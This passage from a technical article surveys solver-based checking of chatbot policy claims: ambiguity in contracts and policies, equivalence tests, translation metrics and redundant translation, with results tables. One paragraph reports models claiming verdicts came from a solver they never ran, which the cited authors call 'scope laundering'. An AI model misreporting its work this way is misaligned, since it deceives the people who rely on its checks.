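An and colleagues found a similar problem in Ryanair's policy. One clause provides that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is at least five hours late, and it is unclear whether this covers passengers who took the flight anyway. With a variable `delayHours` for the delay, the competing rules are:

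```
(=> (>= delayHours 5) isRefundEligible)

(=> (and (>= delayHours 5) (not didPassengerTravel))
    isRefundEligible)
```

Suppose a chatbot promises a refund to someone who flew six hours late. If the formalization leaves out the condition that the passenger must not have travelled, the promise is valid. If it includes the condition, the promise is at best satisfiable, and it is invalid if another rule denies refunds to people who travelled. The rest of the document does not settle whether the condition applies. Other clauses state it explicitly, so the airline may have left it out here on purpose or thought it obvious.

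### Contracts under strict logic

Even when a sentence has one clear meaning, a claim about it can depend on an unstated assumption. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in contracts. It started from ContractNLI, a set of claims about 607 real non-disclosure agreements, each labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral based on how people would ordinarily interpret the contract.

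Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 of the claims using a solver's definitions of entailment and contradiction, and marked everything else neutral. This moved 71 labels from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. Another 18 changed from neutral, 14 of them to entailment, and two switched between entailment and contradiction. The published totals for the new labels add up to 500, not 400, so the share that changed is between 22% and 27%.

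Some of the changes are easy to defend. One agreement lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The claim that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement does not follow, because the clause does not guarantee that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Other changes seem pedantic. Another agreement covers all information regardless of the form in which it is disclosed or recorded. Wang and colleagues label the claim that this may include spoken information as neutral, because the text does not establish that speech is a form of disclosure.

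The strict standard also has its own assumptions. The guidelines tell annotators that an obligation to disclose implies permission to disclose. Most people would agree, but in first-order logic MustDisclose and MayDisclose are unrelated predicates unless a formula connects them.

In another example from the guidelines, a company may disclose information to its affiliates, and the claim is that the company "may disclose confidential information". The guidelines label the claim neutral, which is right if it means that the company may disclose the information to anyone. If it means only that the company may disclose the information to someone, the claim follows if the company has an affiliate.

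Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of the labels. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.627. They disagreed mostly about whether a claim was entailed or neutral, and a logician decided those cases.

### Models against the solver

Wang and colleagues then rewrote some of the neutral claims so that they no longer depended on an unstated assumption, which brought the set to 610 claims. They tested five models in four ways. In the "direct" method, the model read the contract text and the guidelines and gave a label. The "long prompt" method used the prompt for translating into logic but asked only for a label. In the "model on formulas" method, the model translated the text and the claim into logic and reported a label, which it was instructed to get by running the solver. In the last method, Z3 computed the label from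 the model's formulas. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%.

| Model | Direct | Long prompt | Model on formulas | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

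Z3 scored lower than the models' own reading of the formulas in every row, but much of this gap comes from faulty code. After three rounds of repair, Z3 still had no usable program for 28.7% of Llama's cases, 23.6% of DeepSeek's, 15.6% of Qwen's and 6.1% of GPT-OSS's. Without those cases, Z3's accuracy rises to about 59% for DeepSeek, 57% for Qwen and 64% for GPT-OSS.

Claude's code always ran in the end, but the paper's figures for its accuracy with Z3 conflict. The breakdown of wrong labels adds up to only 12%, which implies 88% accuracy, higher than Claude's accuracy when it read the formulas itself. The accuracy table gives 74.5%. So it is unclear whether the solver did better or worse than the strongest model.

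For a checker, it matters most how often a method reports entailment when the right label is neutral, because that is a false approval. These are the shares of all claims where this happened:

| Model | Direct | Model on formulas | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 15.4% | 12.6% |
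| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 18.8% | 11.3% |

Using Z3 led to the fewest of these mistakes for every model except GPT-OSS. Some remained because the models' translations, which Z3 worked from, sometimes included invented assumptions. For example, one contract required each party to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions and a clause about obligations that survive the agreement, none of which were in the text. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it instructed the models to write out the background assumptions of contract law, while the strict labels gave no credit for them.

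Models also presented verdicts as solver results without running a solver. They output "entailment" or "contradiction" where Z3 returned "neutral" on the same material. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". It happened in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS and 52.5% with Qwen (28.6% excluding invalid inputs). An application should therefore run the solver itself and read the verdict from the solver's output, never from a model's account of it.

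### Strict logic or the ordinary reading

The argument for strict logic is that anyone can see which assumptions a verdict rests on. If a model may add whatever assumptions seem natural, nobody knows which ones it added, and the results above suggest it will often add too many. The argument against strict logic is that contracts and policies rely on background knowledge that their readers share. For example, Wang and colleagues point out that lawyers take contractual obligations to exclude illegal conduct even when the contract does not mention it. A checker that lacks this assumption will misjudge what the contract requires.

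The first standard covers what the text alone guarantees, while the second covers what the contract means to a lawyer. It seems best to start from strict logic and add background assumptions as explicit rules that someone has accepted. The claim about spoken information would then be provable, and the proof would list the rule that speech is a form of disclosure. VeriCoT also makes such premises explicit, but it has a language model propose and judge them.

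Wang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, letting a lawyer decide which unstated assumptions to accept. When a claim comes out neutral, a solver would look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make it entailed or contradicted, and the lawyer would accept or reject them. Lawyers would not have to list all their background knowledge in advance, but the smallest set of assumptions is not always the most plausible.

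### Asking about a case that separates the readings

People who can't read formulas can still answer a question about a concrete case. For the park, one could ask: "A senior pays a $38.125 fee with 15 credits and the rest in cash. Is the tax $3.21 or $3.81?" For the airline, one could ask whether a passenger who took a flight that left six hours late gets a refund. A solver can find such cases by searching for situations where one formula is true and the other is false.

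Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*) built such a procedure into Monty, a tool that translates programmers' descriptions of their code into formulas that a computer can test. One description, of a Java method that inserts an element into a list, says that the list should afterwards hold the element at the given position if that position is valid.

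Monty uses a language model to generate several formulas, five in this example. It runs the Java code on generated inputs to see which formulas hold, and a language model scores how well each one covers the description. Monty keeps the best-scoring formula that passed the tests and the best-scoring one that failed. In the example, these two differ only when the inserted element is null, which one formula handles correctly and the other crashes on. Monty shows this case to the programmer, who decides whether the description should hold there, and keeps the formula that matches the answer.

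A formula that fails the tests can be worth keeping, because the code might be wrong. Suppose the description is "x is positive" and the program sometimes produces 0. A tool that always picks the reading that fits the code would pick x ≥ 0 and hide the bug. A policy checker that picked whichever reading made the chatbot's answer valid would likewise hide the chatbot's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues ran Monty on 541 descriptions with each of two models. Monty asked a question when one of its two formulas was correct in only 31 of the 1,082 runs, and it then chose the correct formula in 26 of them. A program that knew the correct formula answered in place of a programmer, so the experiment doesn't measure how well real programmers would answer.

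Amazon's service does something similar when its language models disagree about a claim. It returns two translations and up to two scenarios that show how they differ. The developer can then ask the user about the difference. This works when the user's words are unclear, as in "Can they take leave?" But a customer can't say how the park taxes credits, so that question has to go to whoever wrote the policy.

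### Making the wording more exact

Another remedy is to rewrite the text until only one reading is left. Hall and Eiers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 dialysis requirements five times, and a solver compared the formulas. For 12 requirements, the formulas were not all equivalent. The solver supplied cases on which they differed, such as a temperature of exactly 33°C, and the model used these to rewrite the requirement. After rewriting, all five translations agreed for every requirement. This shows that the model translates the new wording consistently, but the model also chose the meaning, so somebody who knows the machine still has to confirm that 33°C should count as safe. The system therefore presents the rewritten requirement to the user for review.

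One can also make the variable descriptions more precise without changing the source text. If a description does not specify how to write percentages, for example, one model may translate "5%" as 5 and another as 0.05. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) introduced a workflow that automatically analyses the policy model and proposes new descriptions and type definitions, which the user reviews and accepts. The announcement gives no figures for how much this reduces ambiguity.

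Better variable descriptions make translations agree, but they can do so by ruling out the meaning the speaker intended. AWS's recommended description of `tenureMonths` covers all references to length of service "or seniority". With that description, the models will probably all translate "senior staff" as long-serving employees, even if the speaker meant managers.

### Keeping several readings

If nobody can settle the question in time, the checker can test the claim under each reading and approve it only if it follows under all of them. This is logically equivalent to joining the readings with "or" and using the result as a premise. The park chatbot's answer follows if the tax falls on the fee but not if it falls on what the visitor spends, so the checker would not approve it. The method depends on finding the readings first. Language models can propose them, and a grammar can generate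 some, such as those that differ in quantifier scope.

A system can also show the user all the readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes giving several answers, each with the interpretation it assumes, so the user doesn't have to answer a clarifying question first. The park's chatbot could reply that $35.40 is enough with three packs of credits if the park taxes what visitors spend, but not if it taxes the fee.

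Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, order the readings by strength. Their example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes four formulas, which require every request to have:

- mutual TLS (both sides present certificates) and a signed token that permits payments
- mutual TLS and an approved network address
- mutual TLS
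- valid credentials of any kind

A solver shows that each of the formulas with an extra condition implies plain mutual TLS, which implies valid credentials. The search then starts from the strongest formulas that satisfy the rule and moves towards weaker ones. At each step, a language model decides whether the extra cases that the weaker formula allows still satisfy the rule in its context. The search stops when the answer is no, and the formulas it has reached are safe to enforce. A search in the other direction finds the strongest formulas that the rule guarantees, which are safe to assume. The cases in between are ambiguous, and the system describes them with a formula. For example, if the searches ended at mutual TLS with a token and at valid credentials, the open question would be whether requests with valid credentials count as authenticated when they lack the certificates, the token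 or both.

A policy checker should use the weaker reading of an ambiguous rule and the stronger reading of an ambiguous conclusion, because overly strong rules and overly weak conclusions produce false approvals. The airline's delay rule is weaker with the travel condition than without it, so the version with the condition is safer to use until the airline clarifies the clause.

On 20 security rules that experts assessed, Acar and Goldweber's method never chose an unsafe formula. Choosing the most common formula was unsafe in 25% of cases. Asking the same language model about each formula as a whole, with no ordering, also led to an unsafe choice in 25% of cases, and in another 30% the model rejected every formula. However, a method that fails one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of making no errors on 20 cases. On 152 further rules, a language model flagged suspicious choices,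 and the researchers confirmed that three were unsafe. They checked only the flagged choices, so there may be more. The method's guarantee holds only if the language model never wrongly accepts a step.

A checker can also return no verdict, as Amazon's service does when its translations disagree. Developers can lower the number of translations that must agree, but AWS calls this a last resort because it lets more wrong translations reach the solver.

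## Testing whether two translations mean the same

A solver can often decide whether two formulas are equivalent without any information about the sentence they came from. The checker asserts that the formulas differ and runs the solver. If the result is `unsat`, no situation makes one formula true and the other false, so they are equivalent. If it is `sat`, they differ, and the solver can print a situation where one is true and the other false. Researchers use this test to grade a translation against a reference formula. It can also compare several translations of the same text when there is no reference.

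### The script and its counterexample

Suppose a museum has the rule "You may enter only if you have a ticket." One translation has the arrow the right way round and another reverses it. This script compares them:

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-const hasTicket Bool)
(declare-const mayEnter Bool)
(define-fun onlyIf () Bool (=> mayEnter hasTicket))
(define-fun converse () Bool (=> hasTicket mayEnter))
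(assert (not (= onlyIf converse)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

`define-fun` gives a formula a name, and `=` between two truth values means "exactly when". The first line makes the solver keep the situation it finds, and the last line prints it. The output might be:

```
sat
(
  (define-fun hasTicket () Bool true)
  (define-fun mayEnter () Bool false)
)
```

This visitor has a ticket but is not allowed to enter, perhaps because the museum is full. The museum's rule permits that, so `onlyIf` is true, but `converse` is false. The formulas also differ for a visitor who is allowed to enter without a ticket, and the solver could have printed that case instead.

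The test doesn't show which formula is stronger. For that, the solver has to run twice, once looking for a situation where formula A is true and B is false, and once for the reverse:

| A true, B false | B true, A false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `unsat` | `unsat` | A and B are equivalent |
| `unsat` | `sat` | A is stronger |
| `sat` | `unsat` | B is stronger |
| `sat` | `sat` | Neither follows from the other |

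The museum formulas belong in the last row. *Identifying and Explaining (Non-)Equivalence of First-Order Logic Formulas* (Vehlken, Zeume and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same pair of checks for logic courses, so that students learn whether their formula is too restrictive or too permissive.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) point out in *The Faithfulness Gap* that a program that makes only one of the two runs can mistake a stronger formula for an equivalent one. Suppose a model translates the museum's rule as `(= mayEnter hasTicket)`, which admits everyone with a ticket. This formula entails `onlyIf`, so a program that checks entailment only in that direction accepts it, which creates the same risk of false approvals as the library's reversed arrow.

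### Types and background rules

The park policy gives a discount to visitors over 65. One translation might use "age over 65" and another "age at least 66":

```
(declare-const age Int)
(assert (not (= (> age 65) (>= age 66))))
```

If `age` is an integer, the solver returns `unsat`, because no whole number lies between 65 and 66. If `age` is a real number, it returns `sat` and an example such as 65.5. Both answers are correct for the declared type, but the integer version can't detect that the translations treat a visitor aged 65.5 differently.

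Facts about the subject can change the answer too. In one exercise that Vehlken and colleagues describe, every software package has exactly one maintainer, and one rule concerns packages that don't have the same maintainer. Here are two possible formulas for "x and y have different maintainers":

- ∃m (Maintains(m, x) ∧ ¬Maintains(m, y))
- ∀m (Maintains(m, x) → ¬Maintains(m, y))

If x had two maintainers and shared one of them with y, the ∃ formula would be true and the ∀ formula false. The two formulas are equivalent only because each package has one maintainer. The script therefore also asserts the background rules, Γ, and the solver tests whether Γ ∧ ¬(A ↔ B) can be true.

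The background for testing a rule's translation should contain only definitions and undisputed facts, such as this one. It should not include the policy's own rules. Every rule follows from the full policy model, so any two rules are equivalent given that model. If the library's whole policy model served as background, a formula for the opening hours would pass as a translation of the rule about films.

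There is good reason to include the policy's rules when comparing two translations of a claim, because the solver already assumes them when it checks the claim. If the translations' premises are equivalent given the rules, and so are their conclusions, both translations will always get the same finding. Including the rules avoids disagreements about cases that can't occur.

It also hides disagreements about cases that a faulty rule excludes. The literal translation of the park policy implies that seniors never use credits. Given that translation, "a senior who uses credits gets 25% off" and "a senior who uses credits gets 90% off" are equivalent, because both are vacuously true. If the background rules contradict each other, all formulas are equivalent under them. Two more solver runs detect these problems. One asserts only the background rules, and the other adds the condition in question,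 here that a senior uses credits. If either returns `unsat`, the agreement is not evidence that the translations mean the same.

### When the solver cannot decide

Equivalence of first-order formulas is undecidable, like entailment. A formula is true in every situation exactly when it is equivalent to a trivially true formula, so a program that decided equivalence could also be used to decide entailment.

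Equivalence checks have trouble mostly with formulas that differ. If two first-order formulas are equivalent, a complete prover will eventually find a proof, though perhaps not within the time limit. If they differ, the search may never end, because they may differ only in infinite situations. For example, "There are no requests" and "Every request is followed by a later request" agree in every finite situation, because if there are finitely many requests, one of them comes last. They differ only when there is an endless series of requests.

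In practice, solvers can usually tell quickly whether two short formulas are equivalent. Vehlken and colleagues used the theorem prover Vampire to compare 125,970 student formulas with their instructors' solutions. It decided every pair within 20 seconds, and all but 26 within 120 milliseconds. For 99.14% of the pairs that differed, Vampire or a generator of small random situations also found a counterexample. Amrollahi and colleagues found that Z3 answered every query about the Texas rules in under a second. Both projects used fixed vocabularies and compared single rules, so checks on a whole policy model may take longer.

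Vehlken and colleagues also used the test to explain mistakes. Their program makes a small change to the student's formula, such as reversing an arrow or replacing a quantifier, and tests it again. If the changed formula is equivalent to the solution, the change shows what was wrong. The program also checks whether the formula lacks a predicate that every correct answer needs. These methods explained 52% of the wrong attempts.

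Provers leave more cases undecided in the proof assistant Lean. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that their prover missed about 7% of provable implications within 30 seconds. How a study counts undecided cases affects its results. In the tests by Brunello and colleagues, a correct translation that Z3 couldn't decide would have counted as wrong. Counting undecided cases as failures is cautious for a checker, but a program that offers to explain how two translations differ should separate them from proven differences, since it has found no difference to explain.

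### Aligning different vocabularies

When two formulas use different symbols, a program has to decide which ones correspond before the solver can compare them.

Vossel and colleagues match predicates by spelling. They count the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into the other, adjust for length, and treat the names as the same if the result is below a threshold. This matches names such as HasWheel and HasWheels. But it can also match opposites such as "eligible" and "ineligible", which differ by two letters out of ten, and miss synonyms such as "car" and "automobile".

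Suo and Emami try to match a translation's symbols to the reference's using exact matches, dictionary forms, shared parts of names and embeddings. They tested this on translations by GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. When the models could choose their own predicates, 71% to 78% of the translations contained predicates that the reference lacked, and the matching resolved only 59% to 65% of those predicates. When GPT-4.1 was given the reference's predicates, all the predicates matched. Their system marks a translation as outside its scope if important symbols remain unmatched, and 93% of these marks were correct.

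No renaming can align a single predicate with a combination of several. Brunello and colleagues give the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country" and two formulas for it:

- ∀x (Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) → EUCountry(x))
- ∀y (CountryInEU(y) → EUCountry(y))

The solver needs a background rule that defines the combined predicate, ∀x (CountryInEU(x) ↔ Country(x) ∧ InEU(x)). With this rule, the formulas are equivalent. But the definition, whether written by a person or a language model, depends on a judgment about meaning that the solver can't check.

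### Scores for partial agreement

An exact equivalence test fails a formula with one wrong bound just as it fails one that is entirely wrong. Researchers have therefore used graded scores to rank translations or to compare formulas with different symbols.

The LE (logical equivalence) score comes from *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models* (2023), which also introduced MALLS. It is the share of truth-table rows in which two formulas agree, after their predicates are paired up. Brunello and colleagues apply it to the EU formulas. They pair InEU with CountryInEU, and pair Country, which has no counterpart, with a dummy. The formulas agree in seven of the eight rows, so a correct translation scores 0.875, even though the remaining row describes an impossible case, a "country in the EU" that is not a country. The score also ignores quantifiers, so a formula with ∃ in place of ∀ still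 gets a perfect score.

Formulas can also be compared with BLEU, a machine translation score that counts shared runs of up to four tokens. It gives the two EU formulas only 0.18. BERTScore compares embeddings, and Smatch++ compares formulas as graphs. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics*, altered 1,000 formulas from MALLS and scored each one against its original. A good score would drop sharply in the first three rows of the table and hardly at all in the last, where only names change and the logic stays the same.

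| Change | BLEU | BERTScore | Smatch++ | LE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap ∀ and ∃ | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Add or remove negations | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Swap "and" and "or" | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Replace names with generic letters | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Swapping the quantifiers, which can turn a rule for everyone into a statement about one person, lowers each score by at most 0.06. Changing names, which doesn't affect the meaning, lowers BLEU more than any of the three changes in meaning.

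Thatikonda and colleagues also compared each score's ranking of GPT-4o's translations with that of a language model, o3-mini. BERTScore's ranking was closest to o3-mini's, though none of the logical changes in the table affects BERTScore much. GPT-4o's translations of a sentence probably differed more in the names they used than in their logic.

Brunello and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared LE scores with Z3's equivalence results. On FOLIO, all four of their models had an average LE score of 0.91 or 0.92, but the share of translations that Z3 found equivalent ranged from 72% to 80%.

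*FOLBench* (2026) instead rewrites both formulas into a standard form and checks whether the results are identical. For example, ¬(P ∧ Q) and ¬P ∨ ¬Q get the same standard form, and the order of conditions is ignored. A match is good evidence of equivalence if the rewriting rules are sound, but a mismatch proves little because a fixed list of rules can't cover every equivalence, such as the one between "over 65" and "at least 66" for whole numbers.

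### Quizzing a translation

Suo and Emami's Structural Inference Verification (SIV) metric uses a prover and still gives partial credit. It derives two sets of test formulas from the reference translation, called positive and contrastive probes. A correct translation must entail all the positive probes, which catch translations that are too weak, and none of the contrastive probes, which catch translations that are too strong.

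The example sentence is "Every car has a black, round wheel." The positive probes are the reference formula and four weaker ones. The weaker ones state that for every car there is, respectively, a wheel, a black wheel, a round wheel, and a wheel that the car has. One contrastive probe drops the condition about cars, so it states that everything has a black, round wheel. Ten operations, such as swapping a quantifier or reversing an arrow, produce the contrastive probes. Vampire checks whether each result is stronger than the reference or incompatible with it, and the program discards those that are neither.

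The score combines both sets:

score = 2p / (p + n + w)

Here n is the number of positive probes, p is how many of them the translation entails, and w is how many contrastive probes it wrongly entails. A translation that omits "black" entails three of the five positive probes and no contrastive ones, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75. Both failed probes concern blackness, which points to the mistake. The faulty formula in which holding companies hold every company scores 0.67.

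To test whether the score follows the severity of errors, Suo and Emami altered FOLIO formulas in known ways and used Vampire to confirm how each result related to the original. These are the average scores for 372 formulas:

| Formula compared with the reference | SIV | LE | Smatch++ | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Stronger | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
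| Weaker, main structure intact | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Weaker, main structure broken | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

Smatch++, BLEU and BERTScore all score the most damaged formulas higher than the mildly weakened ones. SIV ranks them correctly, and the severity of the damage explains 80% of the variation in its scores, compared with at most 17% for any of the other metrics.

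As the row for stronger formulas shows, an overstated rule scores 0.93 on average because it still entails every positive probe. In policy checking, such a rule can produce false approvals. Dropping one condition from a rule lowered the score by only 0.17 on average. A system that accepted every translation scoring above 0.9 would let many overstated rules through.

Suo and Emami then had GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B translate 150 FOLIO sentences, producing 434 usable translations. A language model flagged suspected errors, and an expert reviewed every flagged translation and some others. SIV averaged 0.80 on the translations judged correct and 0.20 on those with major errors, while BERTScore averaged 0.89 and 0.82 on the same two groups. The exact Z3 test accepted none of the translations with major errors, but it also rejected 42% of the correct ones, probably in part because some of FOLIO's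 reference formulas are wrong.

There is weak evidence that SIV separates correct translations from wrong ones better than other metrics do. Only 185 translations had a compatible vocabulary, and 10 of those were wrong. A randomly chosen correct translation outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time with SIV, 81% with Smatch++ and 80% with LE, but the differences are not statistically significant.

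One wrong translation got a perfect score because none of the ten operations produces a probe for its mistake. The model had translated "if ... then" as "exactly when", as in `(= mayEnter hasTicket)`. Adding an eleventh operation lowered the score to 0.89. There may be other gaps, since the score can detect only the overstatements that its probes cover.

The probes are also worse at showing what kind of error occurred than at detecting one. When Suo and Emami swapped the two arguments of a relation, turning "x owns y" into "y owns x", the score fell in 99.8% of cases. The pattern of failed probes identified the swap in 88% of plain facts about named things, but in only 8% to 13% of the most common kinds of general rule. A general rule and its swapped version can both be vacuously true, so Vampire can't prove them incompatible, and the program discards the probe that would have identified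 the swap.

### What equivalence tests for Lean add

In mathematics, background facts cause more trouble, because Lean's library of proved theorems is available in every comparison. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean has accepted proofs of both, so each implies the other and they are logically equivalent. A better prover makes this worse, because it can prove more unrelated statements equivalent.

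Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, limit the problem by restricting how the prover may derive each statement from the other. They tested their method, BEq+, on 3,752 translations that people had marked as right or wrong. Its precision was 98%, but its recall was 48%, so it rejected about half of the correct translations. Its overall scores for 65 combinations of model and method still closely tracked human judgments of accuracy, so it is more useful for comparing systems than for judging a single translation. BEq+ also wrongly accepted 94% to 96% of the pairs that Yu and colleagues chose because they were unrelated but logically equivalent.

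*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) limits the steps a proof may use to get from one statement to the other. A proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite a part with an equation from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement, and a program checks the finished proof for any other kind of step. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for equivalence proofs without restricting its methods, it produced valid proofs in both directions for 45 of 104 pairs that were not equivalent in meaning. The program rejected all of these proofs. Under the best of four prompts, the program accepted proofs for 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81%). Li and colleagues had themselves relabelled the 104 pairs as non-equivalent, mostly after their own programs had failed to accept them, so these figures somewhat favour their method.

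Failing to prove two statements equivalent doesn't show that they differ, so Yu and colleagues' program returns "inconclusive" when it can prove neither equivalence nor difference. In *Sage* (2026), a language model proved the system's translation equivalent to the human reference for 70 of 91 competition problems. Eleven stayed undecided because the two versions represented the problem differently, for example with a triangle described by its corners in one and by its side lengths in the other. Eight other disagreements came from faulty or unfinished references.

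Yu and colleagues also compare premises with premises and conclusions with conclusions. The same comparison applies to policy checking, where a test that compared only whole "if ... then" statements could miss a difference that changes the verdict. Suppose a handbook denies parental leave to anyone with less than a year's service, and a chatbot promises leave to an employee with 3 months. One translation has the premise "3 months' service" and the conclusion "eligible". Another has the premise "not eligible" and the conclusion "not 3 months' service". The two are equivalent as whole statements, but Amazon's service would class the first as invalid and the second as satisfiable, because being ineligible doesn't determine how long someone has worked there.

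## Translating several times and comparing the results

A checker has no reference formula for a new customer question, but it can have several models translate the question and compare the results. An and colleagues call this method redundant translation. A clear sentence has one right meaning but can be mistranslated in many ways. If the translators make unrelated mistakes, their wrong formulas will rarely match, so a match is evidence that the formula is right.

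### How Amazon's service scores a translation

The algorithm takes a question and answer, the policy model and a list of language models, three in the published tests. It has four steps:

1. Each language model translates the text into a list of pairs, each with premises P and a conclusion C.
2. The program goes through every pair in every list.
3. For each pair, it counts the translations that entail P → C without entailing ¬P.
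4. It divides the count by the number of models. The result is the pair's confidence score.

In step 3, the solver treats each pair in a translation as an "if ... then" statement. A translation that passes the test supports the pair.

To see how the scores come out in the park example, let S stand for the premises that the visitor is a senior, it is the low season, and she has $35.40. Suppose two models translate the chatbot's "No, $35.40 is not enough" correctly and the third leaves out the "not".

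| Pair | Model 1: S → ¬Entry | Model 2: S → ¬Entry | Model 3: S → Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S → ¬Entry | supports | supports | does not | 2/3 |
| S → Entry | does not | does not | supports | 1/3 |

By default the service requires a score of 3/3, so it returns both pairs as "translation ambiguous". If the developer lowers the threshold to 2/3, the solver checks S → ¬Entry against the policy, and only the other pair counts as ambiguous.

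The test requires entailment in only one direction, not equivalence, so the models can divide the text differently. One model might write a single pair whose conclusion is that the employee is eligible for leave and that her job is safe, while another might write a separate pair for each conclusion. The two translations still support each other's pairs.

One-way entailment also has a cost, which An and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose an employee writes only that she works full-time, and the chatbot tells her that she is eligible for leave. The handbook also requires more than 12 months' service. Two models translate this faithfully, and the third invents a premise:

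- Models 1 and 2: isFullTime → eligible
- Model 3: (isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths = 18) → eligible

If all full-time employees are eligible, then so are those with 18 months' service. All three translations therefore support model 3's pair, which scores 3/3, while the faithful pair scores 2/3. At the strictest threshold, the solver checks model 3's pair, with its invented premise, and finds it valid, while the faithful pair comes back as ambiguous. A developer who judges the whole answer by its worst finding will not approve the answer, but one who looks for any valid finding will. Requiring whole translations to entail each other in both directions would prevent this error.

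The condition about ¬P in step 3 excludes vacuous support. For example, one translation might conclude that the employee is not eligible, while another contains the pair "if she is eligible, her job is safe". The first translation rules out the pair's premise, so it entails the pair whatever the pair's conclusion is. Without the condition, this entailment would count as agreement.

The score compares the translations without using the policy's rules. If one model uses `tenureMonths` and another uses `monthsOfService`, their translations don't support each other, even if a rule makes the two variables equal. Redundant translation is also slow for a live chat, since a check with three model calls takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

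### The effect on false approvals

An and colleagues tested the method on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, running each pair three times for a total of 1,689 decisions. They built the pairs from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. To create wrong answers, they removed a condition, reversed the answer, or merged contradictory conditions. The final set had 377 valid pairs and 186 others.

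| Translation accepted when | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model translates | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| All three agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% | 14.9% |

The soundness rate rose mainly because the service approved about half as many claims. Requiring all three models to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 right ones. Randomly dropping approvals until 169 right ones remained would have left about 14 wrong ones, compared with the 10 left by requiring agreement. With numbers this small, and each question counted three times, that difference could be due to chance.

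A rough calculation from the totals, assuming the two extra translators act independently of each other, suggests that each supports a right approval about 73% of the time and a wrong one about 61% of the time. These rates are so close that agreement is only weak evidence that an approval is right.

This is partly because nobody had corrected the policy models in this test. If a rule is wrong, three faithful translations of the claim all get the same wrong verdict, so comparing them can't reveal the error. In a small test on Ryanair's refund policy, 2 of 13 approvals were wrong before people corrected the policy model, and none of 20 were wrong afterwards. The published figures don't show how many of the 10 wrong approvals in the larger test came from faulty rules rather than faulty translations of the claim.

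The other explanation is that models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose each of three translators gets a sentence wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are wrong is p³. If p is 10%, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time and all three are right 72.9% of the time. Even if the wrong translations always matched, only about one unanimous result in 730 would be wrong.

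Now suppose that some sentences mislead every translator, perhaps because a variable's description is misleading or the vocabulary lacks a predicate. Let s be the probability of such a sentence, and let q be each translator's error rate on the rest. The probability that all three are wrong is

s + (1 − s)q³

If s is 2% and each translator's overall error rate is still 10%, then q is about 8.2% and all three translators are wrong 2.05% of the time. That is twenty times the rate for independent errors, and one unanimous result in 38 is wrong. With five translators the rate is 2.00%, and adding more can't bring it below s.

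Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. One reason is that all the teams work from one specification. Where it is ambiguous or incomplete, programmers with similar training tend to misread it in the same way, as do translators working from the same sentence. Later work found that voting can still make software more reliable, but by less than it would if failures were independent.

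The same holds for code written by language models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability expected if their failures were independent. When a single model wrote all three programs, the figure was below 30%.

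### How much models' errors overlap

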